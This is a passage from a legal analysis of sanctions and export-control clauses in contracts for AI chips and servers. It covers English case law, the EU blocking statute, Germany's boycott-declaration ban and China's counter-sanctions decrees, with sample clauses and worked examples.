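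The court held that the shipowner only had to judge reasonably that there was a real risk. It distinguished the insurance case partly on the wording, since this clause listed exposure in addition to prohibition. The circumstances also differed, because a shipowner has to decide quickly and usually knows less than its customer about who controls the cargo. An insurer does not have to decide a claim "in the heat of the moment", and the insurers in the steel case wanted to avoid a payment they already owed. The shipowner's refusal left its customer free to order a different voyage.

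The customer had sent a letter from Neftisa and opinions from two international law firms to show that there was no problem, but they had the opposite effect. The letter was brief and covered only Russian law, and the opinions assumed that the brother was acting independently, which was the fact in dispute. The court thought one of the opinions would have made a reasonable owner more confident that the risk was real. The customer failed to get permission for a further appeal in October 2026, according to the UK Supreme Court's *Tonzip Maritime (Singapore) Pte Ltd v 2Rivers Pte Ltd* (2026), so the ruling stands.

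The table applies these rules to the Seoul sale, assuming the Affiliates Rule is in force. In the last column, the Chinese company has sold 1 per cent of the joint venture to its chairman's brother, which takes its stake just below the threshold.

| What the contract provides | Listed company owns 50 per cent | Listed company owns 49 per cent, chairman's brother 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about sanctions or export law | Seller probably owes damages | Seller probably owes damages |
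| Seller may refuse if delivery "would expose" it to a prohibition | Seller may refuse | Seller must prove that the sale to the brother was a sham |
| Seller may refuse if, in its reasonable judgement, there is a risk of breaking the law | Seller may refuse | Seller can probably refuse if it made basic checks |

### Whether secondary sanctions count as "mandatory" law

Secondary sanctions raise a further difficulty, because American law does not order the foreign company to do anything. In December 2017 an English bank, now called Cynergy, borrowed £30 million for ten years from Lamesa, a Cypriot company. About three and a half months later OFAC listed Lamesa's ultimate owner, the Russian businessman Viktor Vekselberg. A U.S. statute provided that the President "shall" restrict the American accounts of any foreign bank that knowingly handled a significant transaction for a listed person,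 though the President could waive this requirement. Cynergy, which needed an American account for its dollar business, stopped paying interest.

In *Lamesa v Cynergy* (2020), the Court of Appeal considered a loan agreement that excused non-payment "in order to comply with any mandatory provision of law". Lamesa argued that this meant a law that bound Cynergy Bank and directly required it not to pay. The court accepted that the words could bear that meaning but found for the bank. The clause was standard for international banks, which were far more likely to face secondary sanctions than laws that directly stopped them from paying, so on Lamesa's reading it would hardly ever apply. The court also noted that the clause only delayed payment.

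The judges relied most on the EU blocking statute, a law meant to stop European companies from obeying certain American sanctions. The statute treats such sanctions as a "requirement or prohibition" with which a company might "comply". The court reasoned that the drafters of the loan clause must have known this, and so would have thought of Cynergy's refusal as compliance too. The blocking statute did not prohibit that refusal, because it does not list the law Cynergy relied on.

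Lord Justice Arnold did not dissent, but he had doubts, because nobody had shown that the United States would probably penalise Cynergy, and the bank was arguably avoiding a risk rather than complying with a law. That doubt would be stronger in a dispute over chips. The statute in Cynergy's case used the word "shall", whereas the Commerce Department only warns that it may put a foreign data centre on the Entity List. A data centre that turned away a Chinese tenant for fear of being listed might therefore not be complying with "mandatory" law. A clause that mentioned the risk of being listed would be safer for it.

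### Offers to perform in another way

Customers affected by sanctions often propose a workaround. The shipowner MUR had a contract to carry bauxite from Guinea to Ukraine each month for RTI, which had to pay in U.S. dollars. In April 2018 the United States sanctioned RTI's parent company, making delays to dollar payments likely. RTI offered to pay in euros and cover any resulting loss to MUR, but MUR refused and suspended the shipments.

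MUR relied on a force majeure clause, which excuses a party when events prevent performance. The event had to be outside the immediate control of the party relying on it, according to Penningtons' *RTI v MUR Shipping*, and the party's "reasonable endeavors" could not have overcome it. The arbitrators decided that MUR should have accepted payment in euros. The High Court disagreed, but a majority of the Court of Appeal sided with the arbitrators.

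The UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of RTI Ltd v MUR Shipping BV* (2024) explains why the justices unanimously found for MUR. Reasonable endeavours are efforts to perform the contract as the parties wrote it, and this contract required payment in dollars. A party does not give up a valuable right unless the contract makes that clear. The justices also wanted a rule that businesses could apply without arguing over whether substitute performance would do any harm.

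The joint venture in Seoul could therefore not force the London seller to accept a different buyer, such as the joint venture's Korean shareholder. The joint venture would also not have to accept less powerful servers that needed no licence. Either party might want such a solution, because chips are scarce and the alternative is no sale, but the contract has to provide for it.

### What the EU blocking statute forbids

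English judges decide disputes over sanctions clauses mainly by reading the contract, but a blocking law can override its terms. The EU's blocking statute, Regulation 2271/96, dates from 1996 and originally listed three American laws on Cuba, Libya and Iran. After President Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear agreement in May 2018, the European Commission added more American laws on Iran, effective that August.

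Article 5 of the blocking statute prohibits people and companies in the EU from complying with the listed laws, directly or through a subsidiary, "actively or by deliberate omission". Member states set the penalties. A breach was a crime in England when the High Court decided the stolen-steel case, and the United Kingdom has kept its own version of the statute since leaving the EU.

A company may ask the Commission for permission to comply if refusing to do so would seriously damage its interests or those of the EU. In 2020 the Commission gave permission to Clearstream, the German securities depository. Clearstream held dividends for IFIC, a German company that Iran indirectly owned and that the United States had put on its sanctions list. IFIC challenged the decision, and the EU's General Court dismissed the case in July 2023. Permission isn't easy to get. Lupicinio's *JUDGMENT OF THE COURT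 of JUSTICE ON CASE C-124/20* reports a German court's view that a mere risk of economic loss is not enough to get it.

Article 6 lets European companies recover losses caused by the listed laws, including legal costs, from whoever inflicted them. They may be able to seize that party's assets in the EU. This could help a company recover damages that a private opponent had won from it in an American court. It offers little to a company that has lost its account at an American bank, because the bank was obeying the U.S. Treasury, which is hard to sue in Europe.

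### Bank Melli and terminations without reasons

The statute would be easy to avoid if a company could end a contract without giving its reasons. Telekom Deutschland supplied phone and internet services to the German branch of Bank Melli Iran, a state-owned bank. Telekom belongs to a group that earned about half its turnover in the United States. In 2018, after the United States restored secondary sanctions on the bank, Telekom ended all their contracts early without giving reasons or asking the Commission for permission.

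The first German court ruled that Telekom could end the contracts on ordinary notice but had to keep up the service until the notice period ran out. The bank appealed, and the court in Hamburg referred questions about the statute to the EU's highest court. According to Polieri and Nazar, Advocate General Hogan, an adviser to that court, recommended treating a termination as invalid unless the company could justify it by reasons other than complying with U.S. sanctions.

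The judges chose a milder rule, which the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The prohibition imposed by EU law on complying with secondary sanctions* (2021) summarises. The prohibition applies even without an order from an American official, and customers can rely on it in a civil lawsuit. A company may still end a contract without giving reasons, but if the evidence suggests at first sight that it was complying with a listed law, it must prove otherwise.

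German law would have left the whole burden of proof with the bank, which could not see Telekom's internal files. Under the court's rule, the bank could cite the timing and the fact that Telekom had ended every contract at once. Telekom would then need evidence of another motive, such as unpaid bills or a decision to withdraw the same service from all its customers.

If a termination is proven to breach the blocking statute, it is void under German law and the contract continues. The Court of Justice allowed this result only if it was proportionate. The German court had to weigh the statute's aims against the likelihood and size of Telekom's potential losses in the United States. It could also consider that Telekom had apparently never asked for permission.

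This test favours companies that depend on American business. A supplier with half its sales in the United States can argue that keeping an Iranian customer might ruin it, but one that sells only in Europe cannot. The statute is therefore most effective against companies that had less reason to comply with US sanctions. The Commission consulted on reforming it in 2021 but had not proposed an amendment by the end of 2024.

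The ruling also casts some doubt on a suggestion in the stolen-steel case, where Mr Justice Teare saw "considerable force" in the argument that an insurer relying on a sanctions clause is only applying its contract and so is not "complying" with American law. He did not have to decide the point, and a court in the EU might reply that the insurer agreed to the clause in order to comply.

### What the statute means for AI contracts

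The EU blocking statute does not cover U.S. chip controls or outbound investment rules. It applies only to the laws named in its annex, as Elvinger Hoss' *Foreign sanctions* (2022) explains, and those concern Cuba and Iran. A Dutch data centre can therefore refuse a Chinese tenant to comply with the U.S. limit on rented computing power, and a Luxembourg fund can promise an American pension plan that its money will not go to Chinese AI companies, without breaching the statute. Both may still face trouble under Chinese laws against carrying out foreign restrictions.

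The position changes if the customer is Cuban or Iranian. A French cloud company that closed a Cuban university's account to comply with the US embargo might have to defend that decision under the Bank Melli test. The company would have a stronger defence in many cases involving Iranian customers, because the EU restored its own sanctions on Iran in September 2025 and the blocking statute doesn't stop companies from complying with EU law.

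The Commission could add other American laws, including export controls, to the blocking statute's annex. Its 2018 update took effect about three months after President Trump announced that the United States would leave the Iran nuclear deal, so a European company with a five-year contract to rent out chips can't assume that the annex will stay the same.

### Germany's ban on boycott declarations

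German companies also have to consider Section 7 of the Foreign Trade and Payments Ordinance, which is not limited to a list of foreign laws. It prohibits residents of Germany from making a declaration in foreign trade by which they take part in a boycott against another state. A company may decide for itself not to sell to a country, but it may not promise a foreign business partner that it will join a boycott of that country. A breach can lead to a fine of up to €500,000, and a promise that breaks the ban is normally void.

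An exception covers declarations made to comply with one state's economic sanctions against another if the UN Security Council, the EU or Germany has also imposed economic sanctions on that other state. A German distributor can therefore promise an American chip maker not to resell to Russia. The EU has no comparable sanctions against China, so the exception would not clearly cover the same promise about China.

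Much then depends on the wording of the promise. The sample resale clause in the section on chip sales requires the buyer to obtain "any licence that U.S. law requires". It mentions no country and looks like an ordinary promise to obey export law. The sample clause for rented computing power is riskier because it excludes every company with headquarters in a "Restricted Country". If the contract defined that term to mean China, a German cloud company that signed it might be making a boycott declaration. The company could argue that refusing to rent out one kind of chip is not a boycott of a state. A safer clause would refer to the American licence requirement or to named companies on the Entity List.

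### Drafting choices

The London company could have protected itself with a clause like this one:

> (*Trigger*) The Seller may suspend delivery if it reasonably judges that delivery poses a real risk of breaking a Trade Restriction or of leading an authority to penalise or list the Seller. (*Scope*) "Trade Restriction" means any sanctions, export control or investment law of the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union, whether or not it binds the Seller directly. (*Substitutes*) The Seller will accept payment in another currency, and the Buyer will accept another delivery date within 90 days, if this removes the risk. (*Duration*) Delivery resumes when the risk ends. Either party may cancel after 180 days, and the Seller will then return any advance payment as soon as the law allows. (*Blocking laws*) This clause does not apply to the extent that agreeing to it or relying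 on it would break Regulation 2271/96 or section 7 of the German Foreign Trade and Payments Ordinance.

The trigger follows the shipowner's clause rather than the insurers', and it lets the seller decide whether it has been met. Buyers will resist this, and Clifford Chance notes that parties often negotiate such wording heavily. A buyer that has paid in advance might accept suspension on the seller's reasonable judgement but insist on proof of an actual prohibition before the seller can cancel.

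The scope has to mention export controls, because a clause about "sanctions" alone may not cover a licence requirement for chips. The words "whether or not it binds the Seller directly" avoid the argument over mandatory law, which Cynergy won only because the court considered the context. The part on substitutes departs from the result in the bauxite case by requiring each side to accept a different currency or a short delay, but not different chips or a different buyer.

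The last part matters most if one of the parties is in the EU. Loan agreements with German banks often contain a similar provision, under which a borrower's promise about American sanctions does not benefit the German bank where that would be illegal. The other lenders can still rely on the promise.

Clifford Chance recommends that a seller also record why it refused, because a customer or regulator may later challenge the decision. The shipowner won largely on what its searches had shown at the time. In a dispute about Chinese chip buyers, an email that mentions American export law is good evidence for the seller. If the customer is Iranian or Cuban and the seller is in the EU, the same email may prove that the seller broke the blocking statute. Keeping no record would not protect the seller, because the Bank Melli rule can require it to prove that it had another reason for refusing.

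## Chinese laws against carrying out foreign restrictions

Under China's blocking laws, officials may forbid compliance with any foreign measure they judge improper, whereas the EU blocking statute covers only a list of foreign laws. Chinese companies may also sue over some measures that officials have never ruled on. A Shanghai distributor that promises an American supplier not to resell chips to certain Chinese buyers can therefore be sued in China for keeping that promise.

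### The laws of 2020 and 2021

The Ministry of Commerce created the Unreliable Entity List in September 2020. The ministry can list a foreign company that, without a commercial reason, cuts off supplies to Chinese businesses or discriminates against them, and can then restrict the company's trade, investment and staff travel. Unlike the American Entity List, which restricts buyers, the Chinese list mostly threatens sellers that stop selling. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) dates the first listings to February 2023 and counts three in 2024 and 67 in 2025.

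In January 2021 the ministry issued the Blocking Rules, which respond mainly to secondary sanctions. They apply when a foreign law improperly stops Chinese companies from doing normal business with a third country, such as buying oil from Iran. CTILS's *China Upgrades Countermeasure Toolbox* (2026) explains the procedure. A Chinese company that faces such a restriction must report it within 30 days. The ministry and other departments then assess the restriction, and the ministry may order people not to recognise, enforce or comply with it. A Chinese company that needs to comply can apply for an exemption, and the ministry must decide within 30 days of accepting the application. Anyone in China who loses money because someone else obeyed a blocked law can sue for compensation.

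The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law followed in June 2021. It is a statute, so it outranks the ministry's rules. Article 12 forbids any organisation or individual to implement, or help implement, a foreign state's discriminatory restrictions on Chinese citizens or organisations. Victims can sue to stop the conduct and recover their losses. Unlike the Blocking Rules, article 12 does not make a claim conditional on an order from the ministry.

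Mondaq's *首例反外国制裁侵权诉讼案及东莞中院闻泰科技案评析*, a Chinese-language commentary, describes the first concluded suit under article 12. A Chinese engineering company built about $19.5 million of equipment modules for a foreign customer's ship. In June 2024, five days after the company finished the work, another country put it on a sanctions list, and the customer withheld the last $11.86 million. The builder persuaded the Nanjing Maritime Court to arrest the ship and then sued for more than 86 million yuan (about $12 million). The customer obtained a payment licence from the sanctioning country and paid 99.7 million yuan into court as security to free the ship. The parties settled 39 days after the suit began, and the court paid the builder out of the security. The builder had unusual leverage because its customer's ship was in a Chinese port.

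A second case shows that choosing foreign law to govern a contract gives little protection. CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* (2026) reports that a Singaporean carrier refused to deliver goods worth about 5 million yuan because of foreign sanctions on the Chinese company that shipped them. The Shanghai Maritime Court held that the carrier had broken both its contract and the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, although Singapore law governed the bill of lading. China's highest court published the ruling as a typical case in June 2026. The sanctions clauses that English judges have interpreted closely might therefore have very little effect if the customer sued in Shanghai.

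### Decree 835, step by step

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued Decree 835 on 13 April 2026, effective immediately. The decree combines most of the earlier powers in one regulation and extends them beyond sanctions to any "improper extraterritorial jurisdiction", meaning a foreign state's unjustified claim to govern conduct outside its territory.

The Ministry of Justice first works with other departments to decide whether a foreign measure is improper. According to Reed Smith, the ministry considers whether the measure violates international law, whether the foreign state has an appropriate connection to the conduct, whether the measure harms China or Chinese companies, and any other factors it finds relevant. American chip controls would be easy to find improper under this test, since they can apply to a sale between a Japanese company and a Chinese one.

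Once the ministry has identified a measure as improper, no organisation or individual may implement it or help to do so. Debevoise's *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026) notes that the ministry "may" announce its finding, so the ban could in theory apply before companies hear of it.

A company that cannot avoid complying with a foreign restriction may apply to the ministry for a waiver, giving its reasons and the scope it needs. Only Chinese citizens and organisations can apply. Debevoise reads this as including the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies, but the foreign parent cannot apply. Whether the ministry will grant waivers routinely, as in a regular licensing system, or whether they will remain rare is not yet clear.

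If officials suspect that someone is carrying out an identified measure, they can summon that person for a talk and demand a correction. They can also issue a prohibition order against a named company or individual. Anyone who disobeys the order risks fines, exclusion from government purchasing, and limits on trade, data transfers and travel.

Chinese officials can also put foreign companies and individuals on the Malicious Entity List for acts that "promote or participate in" carrying out an identified measure. They can then freeze the listed parties' Chinese assets, refuse them visas and forbid Chinese companies to deal with them. The penalties can extend to any organisation that a listed party controls or helps to set up or run, which is wider than the 50 per cent tests in American law. Morgan Lewis says "promote" might cover lobbying, or urging other companies to drop a Chinese supplier.

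A Chinese company that loses money because someone complied with an improper measure can sue. Squire Patton Boggs' *China's New Countermeasures Regulation* explains that this right depends on the act of compliance, not on the defendant's location, so a foreign company with no operations in China can be sued. Collecting the money from such a company would be much harder, because a Chinese court would have no assets in China to freeze.

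### Decree 834 and the seller's questions

The State Council had published Decree 834, on industrial and supply-chain security, six days earlier. It forbids investigating or collecting information about supply chains in China in breach of Chinese law, so it bears on the questionnaires that chip sellers send their customers. The decree does not define the forbidden activity, and lawyers disagree about how far it goes. Debevoise thinks the decree probably covers unapproved forced-labour audits but probably not ordinary due diligence. Morgan Lewis warns that standard questionnaires and site visits may attract scrutiny. In an analysis published by Conventus Law (2026), a lawyer at the Chinese firm JunHe includes customer due diligence among the practices the decree could affect.

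Debevoise's reading fits the text better, since the decree mostly repeats bans in older laws on espionage, data and statistics, and a buyer that states its own address breaks none of them. But some checks that American guidance recommends, such as asking who the buyer's customers are or sending an auditor to the data centre, involve facts about other companies, which may be trade secrets or protected data. The riskiest inquiry is whether a Chinese company works for the army, which is also the one the outbound rules make most important. If an investor's adviser studies procurement notices to find out, Chinese officials could suspect the adviser of collecting military intelligence.

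Sellers also have fewer outside firms to hire. *China hits back at US with sanctions and tighter export controls* (Baptista, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the commerce ministry barred people and organisations in China from dealing with seven American entities. They included Altana Technologies and Verité Group, and several of the seven work on supply-chain tracing or labour-risk assessment. The ministry accused six of them of supporting American sanctions over Xinjiang, so the orders were not about chips. A chip seller's Shanghai office would still break Chinese law if it hired Altana to screen its customers.

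Decree 834 also lets officials investigate a foreign company that interrupts normal dealings with Chinese parties "in violation of normal market transaction principles", or whose conduct threatens substantial damage to Chinese supply chains. Debevoise thinks this could justify retaliation against companies that refuse sales because of export controls. The JunHe analysis lists semiconductors and industrial software among the sectors the decree treats as critical.

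Which law matters most depends on who refuses to do business with whom. The table follows CTILS's reading of which situations Decree 835 and the Blocking Rules each cover.

| Who refuses a Chinese customer because of U.S. law | Likely Chinese response | Does it need a prior official finding about the U.S. rule? |
|---|---|---|
| An American exporter | Listing as an unreliable entity, or an investigation under Decree 834 | No |
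| A Japanese distributor | An order under the Blocking Rules, because the U.S. rule restricts trade with a third country | Yes |
| A Shanghai subsidiary selling within China | The ban in Decree 835 | Yes |
| Any of them, if the customer sues under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law | Damages and an order to stop | No |

### Orders and lawsuits in 2026

The ministry used the Blocking Rules for the first time on 2 May 2026, more than five years after issuing them. It ordered people in China not to recognise, enforce or comply with the American sanctions on the five independent refineries that had bought Iranian oil. According to Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026), American law requires banks and insurers that operate in China to freeze the refineries' assets, while Chinese law forbids them to do so. The ministry can fine a Chinese party that disobeys,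 but the rules do not state an amount. After visiting China that month, President Trump said he was considering lifting the sanctions.

The first orders under Decree 835 concerned EU inquiries into Chinese companies, not sanctions. On 15 May the justice and commerce ministries forbade anyone in China to assist an EU inquiry into whether the scanner maker Nuctech had received market-distorting subsidies. The European Commission had reportedly demanded extensive information from Chinese banks. On 19 August the Ministry of Justice also forbade assistance with an EU inquiry into the online retailer JD.com, which was buying a German electronics chain. *China counters EU extraterritorial overreach in JD.com probe* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports the ministry's complaint that the EU had demanded "extensive and unnecessary information" held in China.

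These two orders could affect investigations into smuggled chips, because American and Singaporean investigators also need documents from Chinese buyers. If the ministry identified a chip investigation as improper, a buyer could not lawfully help, even if it had consented in its purchase contract to sharing its end-use statements.

The private lawsuits involve more money. Haiyue, a Chinese state-controlled energy company, wired about $40 million to an oil supplier in July 2023 through the American banks Citibank and JPMorgan, and the money never arrived. The U.S. Treasury put the supplier on the SDN List in February 2024, alleging it was a front for Iran's Revolutionary Guard. That May the banks told Haiyue that they had frozen the money or released it to the Treasury's sanctions office. Haiyue sued Citibank's Chinese subsidiary in Shanghai over $27 million and JPMorgan's in Beijing over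 $13.47 million. etnet's *中企起訴摩根大通和花旗提前扣押匯款，收款中資公司其後遭美制裁*, a Hong Kong report, says Haiyue's case relies partly on the banks having stopped the transfers months before the supplier was on any list. Both courts accepted the cases, which were still pending in mid-2026.

American correspondent banks handled the transfers, but Haiyue sued subsidiaries in China. If the courts hold the subsidiaries liable, any American chip company with a Chinese office could be held liable there for refusals its headquarters decided on.

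The other large suit involves Nexperia, a Dutch chip maker that supplies the car industry. The Dutch government intervened in the company in September 2025, alleging that its Chinese chief executive was improperly moving production capacity to a company of his own. A week later an Amsterdam court suspended him and placed almost all the voting rights held by Nexperia's Chinese owner, Wingtech, under an administrator. The government suspended its order that November, but the court's measures remained in force. Wingtech is on the American Entity List, so an ownership test such as the Affiliates Rule could extend the restrictions to Nexperia.

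In May 2026 Wingtech sued Nexperia, two related companies and three executives in the southern Chinese city of Dongguan under article 12, alleging that they helped carry out the Dutch measures. It wants 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) in damages and an order that the defendants work to end the Dutch proceedings or, failing that, hand over Nexperia's shares. Wingtech obtained two court orders before any trial. In August the court froze 2.14 billion yuan of assets, about 27 per cent of the sum claimed, until August 2029. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* (2026) reports that the freeze covers Nexperia's stakes in its Chinese subsidiaries. Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* reports that in November the court also barred six respondents from selling shares in Nexperia or disposing of certain intellectual property.

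Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* says the Amsterdam court responded that month by ordering Wingtech to withdraw some of its Chinese claims or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech says that it will appeal and that the order has no effect in China. Wingtech therefore risks penalties in the Netherlands if it pursues its case, while Nexperia and its executives risk losing assets in China for having followed a Dutch court. If the Dongguan court decides that obeying a home-country court is no defence, a company that was only keeping a contractual promise would have an even weaker argument.

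### A no-resale clause in Shanghai

Suppose an American company makes modest AI servers that most Chinese customers can buy without a licence. It supplies them through a Japanese distributor, whose Shanghai subsidiary buys $12 million worth a year. The American company asks the subsidiary to sign this clause:

> The Buyer will not resell the Products to any party on the U.S. Entity List, or to anyone else to whom U.S. law forbids the sale.

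The subsidiary signs. It later discovers that a robot maker in Hangzhou, which has ordered $1.2 million of servers, is on the Entity List, so it cancels the order and cites the clause. The robot maker buys servers elsewhere for $1.5 million and sues under article 12 for the $300,000 difference.

The clause and the cancellation letter are now the robot maker's best evidence, because together they name the foreign restriction and show that the subsidiary carried it out. The subsidiary might still rather pay $300,000 than lose a $12 million supply. But the robot maker could also ask the court to freeze assets, and the case might attract officials' attention. Delivering the servers would have broken the subsidiary's contract and American export law, and might have put the whole group on the Entity List.

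The parties could try to avoid this with neutral wording:

> The Buyer will resell the Products only to the end users named in Schedule 1, at the addresses given there. The Seller may accept or decline any addition to Schedule 1. Each party will obey the laws that apply to it. If the law prevents a party from performing, that party will tell the other at once, and the Seller may suspend deliveries.

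Suppliers of many goods control who may resell them and to whom, so this clause is not by itself evidence of a foreign restriction. Before accepting an order, the subsidiary also learns whether the American company will approve the customer, so it does not have to cancel the order if the company refuses. Morgan Lewis considers ending a relationship to comply with foreign law the riskiest step a company can take.

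Neutral wording has limits, though. A Chinese court can look past it to the parties' conduct, and an email explaining that the robot maker was declined because of the Entity List would defeat the purpose of the neutral wording. The phrase "the laws that apply to it" is also ambiguous. The subsidiary could argue that an American rule identified as improper under Decree 835 does not apply in China, which would leave the seller without a promise covering that rule. Sellers of some advanced chips also cannot remove every mention of U.S. law from the paperwork, because the Commerce Department requires them to notify the buyer of its rules.

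The subsidiary might instead end the contract on commercial grounds, such as late payment or the customer's refusal to give an installation address. Chinese law leaves room for this, since the Unreliable Entity List is for companies that act without a commercial reason. But the reason has to be true, because officials can inspect premises and collect documents under Decree 835, and a judge will notice if the subsidiary accepted late payment for three years and then ended the contract on the day the customer was listed. A false reason could also cause trouble with the US government, since the company may need to show that it stopped the sale because of the US Entity List.

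The American company could instead take the promise from the Japanese parent and ask the Shanghai subsidiary to sign nothing. The parent can safely name U.S. law in a contract made in Tokyo, at least while no Chinese official or plaintiff knows of it. But it still has to tell the subsidiary not to sell to the robot maker, and the subsidiary has to refuse the sale. According to the JunHe analysis, decisions made abroad and carried out locally can put the Chinese company and its staff at risk. The parent can be sued too, and a Chinese court can freeze its shares in the subsidiary, as happened to Nexperia. The arrangement works better if a Japanese affiliate with no Chinese assets sells directly to the customer, but few distributors with a real business in China are in that position.

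The last option is a waiver, which the subsidiary could request as a Chinese company. It would be useful only after the Ministry of Justice identifies the American rule as improper, and the subsidiary would have to tell the ministry in its application which customer it wanted to refuse and why. A waiver also might not stop the robot maker's lawsuit, because the robot maker would be suing under a statute, which ranks above the decree that provides for the waiver.

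The subsidiary and its supplier could also apply for an American licence to make the sale. Squire Patton Boggs recommends applying even if refusal is likely, because the application is evidence that the company tried to perform. In the Nanjing case, a licence made the settlement possible.

Some sellers will prefer to leave the problem with the Chinese company. White & Case's *China issues new countering improper extraterritorial jurisdiction regulations* describes a contract with strict covenants and few exceptions for local law, so that the Chinese party must either break Chinese law or pay for breaching the contract. This may protect the seller's money, but it does little for export control, because a promise that the subsidiary cannot lawfully keep will not stop the servers from reaching the robot maker. The neutral clause's requirement to report a legal conflict is more useful, because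 it lets the seller stop the next delivery.

### Investment restrictions and China's own export rules

The same conflict affects American groups with funds in China. A parent may sign a compliance agreement with its Chinese fund to prevent investments that the outbound rules prohibit. However, Morgan Lewis warns that blanket policies requiring Chinese subsidiaries to follow foreign sanctions may count as "implementing" or "promoting" an improper measure. A start-up that the fund turned down could use the agreement as evidence in a lawsuit, although it would struggle to prove a loss, since nobody is normally entitled to an investment. A fund set up to invest only in other sectors, such as logistics and consumer goods, would never have to refuse an AI company because of American law.

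China also restricts what its own companies may send abroad. In June 2026 the State Council published rules on outbound investment, known as Decree 837. According to Morrison Foerster, the rules mainly control Chinese investment abroad but also allow countermeasures against foreign investment restrictions that discriminate against Chinese companies. American officials say the decree also covers transfers of technology, commercial data and capital, and may complicate corporate restructuring. A Chinese AI start-up that wants to move to Singapore, as Manus did, will have to take the decree into account.

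China has required licences to export some AI technologies, including personalised recommendation, since 2020. Decree 841 has been in force since 15 September 2026. According to CMS, it means the authorities can stop a Chinese citizen from leaving the country if a breach of the export rules may endanger industrial or technological security. CMS expects Chinese companies to become more cautious and their deals to take longer.

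An American investor who wants to verify a Chinese company's representation about how much computation it used may ask for training logs, code or a call with the engineers. The company's lawyers have to consider whether agreeing would mean exporting technology or data restricted under Chinese law, so a refusal may have an innocent explanation.

China has also begun to control its goods after they leave the country, as the United States does. In April 2026, a day after the EU sanctioned several Chinese companies over Russia, the commerce ministry banned exports of dual-use goods (those with civilian and military uses) to seven European entities. It also forbade foreigners to pass on such goods of Chinese origin to those entities, according to CTILS. A European distributor that sells Chinese components now has to check a Chinese list as well as American ones, and its Chinese suppliers have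 good reason to ask it for end-use statements too.

### How selectively China has used these powers

On 30 November 2026 three American agencies warned companies that six new Chinese decrees made China a riskier place to do business. They said in an announcement, printed in Tulsa Today's *Risk to Businesses in China* (2026), that American companies could face penalties, lawsuits or asset seizures for obeying U.S. export controls. The only uses of Decree 835 they cited were the two orders about EU subsidy inquiries. China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the rules are defensive and target no particular country, and that law-abiding companies "have nothing to worry about" (Xinhua, *Chinese commerce ministry firmly opposes U.S. business advisory on China*, 2026).

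China has listed dozens of foreign companies but has used its blocking powers much more sparingly, so neither account fits the record very well. Morrison Foerster observes that regulators have concentrated on high-stakes international disputes and sensitive sectors, which include AI. Restraint makes commercial sense in the chip trade because Chinese companies want American chips, and China could lose the sales that are still lawful if it punished sellers for turning away the few customers they must refuse.

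Beijing also uses the measures to bargain. In August 2025 it put two Lithuanian banks on a countermeasures list after the EU sanctioned two Chinese banks, and it removed them in April 2026, a day after the EU lifted its sanctions. The Chinese banks had also stopped their Russian business, so the retaliation was at most part of the reason the EU lifted the sanctions, though CTILS presents the case as proof that countermeasures work.

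The Affiliates Rule may be the first major test of these laws for chips. Squire Patton Boggs calls the rule's return an obvious candidate for identification under Decree 835. If the rule comes back in January 2027 and the Ministry of Justice identifies it as improper, a Shanghai distributor could no longer lawfully help to apply it. The distributor would break Chinese law by refusing a customer because a company on a US restricted list owned half of it, and might also break the law by asking for the list of shareholders that an American supplier needs. Both governments have reasons to avoid this conflict. The Straits Times' *US warns on rising risks as China rules target supply chains* reports that President Xi is due in Miami for a summit in mid-December, and that Washington has threatened to double its new 20 per cent tariffs if trade talks collapse.
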